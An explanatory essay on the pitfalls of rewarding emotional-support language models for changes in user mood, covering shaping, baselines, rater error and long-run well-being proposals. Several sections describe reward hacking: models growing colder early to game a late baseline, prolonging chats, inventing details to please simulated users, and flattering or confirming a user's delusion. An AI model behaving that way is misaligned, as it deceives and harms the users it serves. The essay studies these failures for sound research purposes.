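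A user's mood score could serve as the potential, but two details matter. Many training methods discount later rewards, for instance by multiplying them by 0.95 for each turn that passes. Suppose a reply lifts a user's mood from 4 to 7 on the first turn, and it drops back to 4 on the eighth. The rise earns 3 points and the later fall costs only 3 × 0.95⁷ = 2.1, so the model gains 0.9 points for a user who ended where they began. Potential-based shaping avoids this by discounting the new score within each difference:

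added reward = 0.95 × new score − old score

The discounted total is then 0.95⁸ × 4 − 4 = −1.35, the same as if the user's mood had stayed at 4 throughout.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when episodes have a finite length, potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if every final state has zero potential. The added rewards then sum to minus the starting score, whatever the model does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that potential shaping shifts every policy's expected reward by the same starting term. A change reward keeps the user's actual final score, so it alters what the model learns. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding a mood reward to a reward for accurate advice is harmless.

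Rewarding the mood score itself at every turn creates another problem, because a user who stays at 6 for ten turns would add 60 points to the total reward, while one who reaches 9 in three turns and leaves satisfied would add at most 27. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. Dividing the improvement by the number of turns can favour short conversations instead. Zhang and colleagues report this gain per turn as a measure of efficiency, but it would be risky as a reward, because a 2-point improvement in two turns would score higher than a 4-point improvement in eight.

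### Comparing replies to the same opening

EmoLLM is trained with GRPO, which scores each result relative to others with the same starting context. Suppose a user's distress starts at 8, the rater wrongly scores it as 5, and the model generates four different conversations from that opening.

| Conversation | End score | Fall from 8 | Fall from the misread 5 | Fall compared with the group's average |
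|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 2 | +1.5 |

The last column is the same for both baselines because every reward in the group contains the same starting score. Subtracting the group's average removes that score and its error. Subtracting the baseline therefore has no effect, and the poor reliability of change scores is not a problem here. The emotion advantage does not include the baseline. In EmoLLM, the baseline also cancels if all conversations in a group share a single measurement of it.

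The errors in the end scores remain, and they can be large compared with the real differences between replies. If the true end states of four conversations from one opening have a variance of 0.25 and the rater's errors have a variance of 1, the reliability of the end scores within the group is only 0.2. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. When all four conversations leave the user equally calm, the end scores differ only by rater error, but the division gives these differences as much weight as real ones in another group. Feng and colleagues discard groups in which all replies get the same score, but this removes a group with no real differences only if the rater's errors happen to be equal.

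### Comparing conversations that began differently

Because real users don't have the same conversation four times, a developer with a log might instead keep the conversations with the largest improvements and train the model to imitate them. The baseline matters again under this approach.

In the general assistant example, with a correlation of 0.5 between start and end scores, measured distress falls about 3.9 points more than average in the tenth of conversations where it falls most. These users' starting scores are about 2 points above average, and 0.8 of those points come from overestimating their initial distress. Underestimating their final distress adds another 0.8 points to the apparent improvement. The filter therefore selects conversations partly for regression to the mean.

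Filtering by the change in score also selects the wrong examples of good help. A user whose distress falls from 9 to 5 shows a larger improvement than one whose distress falls from 3 to 0, even though the second user could not have improved further. The training data would then include many mediocre replies to very distressed people and few excellent replies to people with smaller worries. Filtering by the end score instead favours users who were calm to begin with. Ranking each conversation only against others with a similar opening would reduce both problems.

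Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable than filtering to a bonus that every reply to the same opening receives. When training makes one reply more likely, the other replies to that opening become less likely, so the bonus has almost no effect on average, though it makes learning noisier. PPO, one of the two methods tested for RLVER, reduces this noise by learning to predict the reward from the conversation so far and comparing each reply's actual reward with the prediction. This resembles Cronbach and Furby's advice to compare people's end scores with the scores predicted from their starting information.

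Wang and colleagues generated one conversation per scenario at a time for PPO and four for GRPO. PPO scored higher than GRPO when the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply (79.2 against 72.0) and lower when it didn't (61.7 against 68.3). At least with these simulated users, GRPO, which compares replies to the same opening with each other, was not clearly better than PPO, which compares them with a predicted reward.

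### Errors that a model can exploit

Random rater error mainly slows learning. Suppose the true end states of conversations with the same opening have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the rater's errors do too. The errors double the variance of the end scores, so the developer needs about twice as many conversations to compare replies with the same precision.

More data doesn't correct a rating error that depends on the reply. Suppose comforting replies reduce distress by 3 points on average, while replies that turn the user toward a practical task reduce it by 2.5. If the rater scores users as 1 point calmer than they are when their messages are about practical tasks, it will record a fall of 3.5 points for the practical replies, and training will favour them.

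The model can exploit a rating error only if its replies can change that error. If the rater always misreads a user's blunt style, the mistake affects all replies to that user equally and cancels when those replies are compared. Rater drift also cancels between conversations of equal length, but if later messages tend to score as calmer, the model can earn a higher reward by prolonging the conversation.

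A model can exploit the baseline if the developer measures it after the model has begun to reply. For example, suppose a user's mood starts at 4 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), and the model tries a warm first reply in one conversation and a cold one in another.

| | Warm first reply | Cold first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mood in the first message | 4 | 4 |
| Mood in the second message | 6 | 2 |
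| Mood in the third message | 5 | 3 |
| Mood in the last message | 7 | 6 |
| Reward if the baseline is the first message | +3 | +2 |
| Reward if the baseline is the second message | +1 | +4 |
| Reward if the baseline is the average of the first three | +2 | +3 |

The warm reply leaves the user in a better mood throughout, but the cold reply gets a higher reward under both later baselines. During training, the model produces replies of varying warmth and the colder ones get higher rewards, so it gradually becomes colder at the start, even without a plan to hurt anyone. Comparing the two conversations doesn't solve this, because their baselines now differ.

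Averaging the user's first three messages to get a baseline, as Anthropic did, is reasonable for describing logged conversations. In training, the first message alone is safer because the user wrote it before the model's first reply, so the model can't influence it. A single message is noisier, but the noise does no harm when all replies in a group share it. The rater should score the first message without seeing the rest of the conversation, because otherwise the reply could still affect the baseline through the rater.

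### When a better mood is a worse outcome

A model can also earn a high reward by truly improving the user's mood in a way that doesn't serve the user. In a small experiment on this, Feng and colleagues trained one version of LUSTER with the sentiment reward alone and compared it with the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Measure | Before | Sentiment reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
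| Llama-3.2-3B | User sentiment | 0.342 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tasks completed | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Missing or invented details | 1.50% | 2.19% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | User sentiment | 0.310 | 0.345 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Tasks completed | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Missing or invented details | 1.38% | 1.79% |

Simulated users became happier with both models, but both models got more details wrong, and the Llama model completed fewer tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even when its information is incomplete or invented. When they also rewarded task success, the Llama model completed more tasks than before, and user sentiment still improved, but by less. A developer can check whether a booking went through, but there is seldom such a clear second measure for emotional support.

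In RLVER, the simulated user may want flattery. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the AI to agree, and in another 57 they want sincere praise. Under the instructions for creating these users, replies that fit the user's hidden intention raise the emotion score. A model that correctly tells a user they share the blame for a quarrel could therefore lose reward. Other scenarios work against flattery, since 66 users want a critical analysis of the problem and 66 want help reflecting on themselves.

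During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move toward genuine empathy. They also found that longer replies alone didn't explain the model's higher scores. This rules out one way of exploiting the reward, but it doesn't show whether the praise was deserved.

Evidence from people adds to the concern. Claude users, for example, often gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which sycophantic models, which agree or approve without good reason, made users less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the AI. They also cite a study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their well-being did not improve, and they note that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models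 too flattering. None of this evidence tests a reward for mood change, but such a reward would create a similar pressure on models to please users.

Delusions are probably the most dangerous case. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may feel relieved when an assistant agrees with him, and irritated when it suggests an ordinary explanation. A reward based on the change in his mood by the end of the conversation would favour the reply that confirms the delusion, even if his mood were measured perfectly.

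### Rewarding long-run well-being

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, optional mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. They would keep current training methods for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge success right away. For personal problems, they want developers to measure later outcomes, such as less regret, progress toward the user's goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

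One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy comforts the user and may be harmless once. Repeated over weeks, the same reply can keep the user from facing the situation, but a reward based on the user's mood in each conversation would count every repetition as a success.

They propose three kinds of training signal, which differ in cost:

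- The cheapest scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or offering support without endorsing a belief. Researchers would still have to check that these behaviours lead to better outcomes.
- A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, so that training doesn't have to wait for the outcome itself.
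- The most expensive compares whole conversations by what users report later, for instance preferring those that led to less regret.

Anderson and colleagues mention potential-based shaping as a way to spread a delayed reward over the turns that led to it, but stress that it can't determine what the reward should be. They would therefore keep truthfulness, support and the user's control over their own decisions as separate targets, and set explicit limits on unjustified agreement, encouragement to escalate and manipulation. These limits matter because a deluded user might still report feeling well a week later.

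The paper also answers four objections. Some people worry that such a mode would feel intrusive, and Anderson and colleagues reply that nobody has to use it. They accept that long-term outcomes are hard to measure and that follow-up raises privacy problems, so they propose collecting minimal data from volunteers. They add that current training on substitutes such as engagement also affects people's lives, without anyone checking how. To address concerns about paternalism, they would let users choose whether the AI acts as an assistant, a collaborator or a coach, have it explain briefly why it disagrees, and let users overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. Some critics would change only the product around the model, but Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against such changes.

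The measurement objection seems the hardest to overcome. Suppose two versions of an assistant differ by 0.1 standard deviations in how users feel a week later. A developer would need about 1,600 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in ten answers, that means about 16,000 conversations per version. A large company could manage this for a few versions, but training compares far more replies. The developer could use predicted outcomes where answers are missing, but the predictions have errors that the model could learn to exploit.

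A developer can't see how the same person's week would have gone after a different reply. Randomly assigning users to versions of the assistant solves this problem for group averages, but the replies may still affect who answers the follow-up. If users whom the assistant upset are less likely to respond, a version that upsets more users could receive the higher reward, so the developer has to compare response rates as well as answers.
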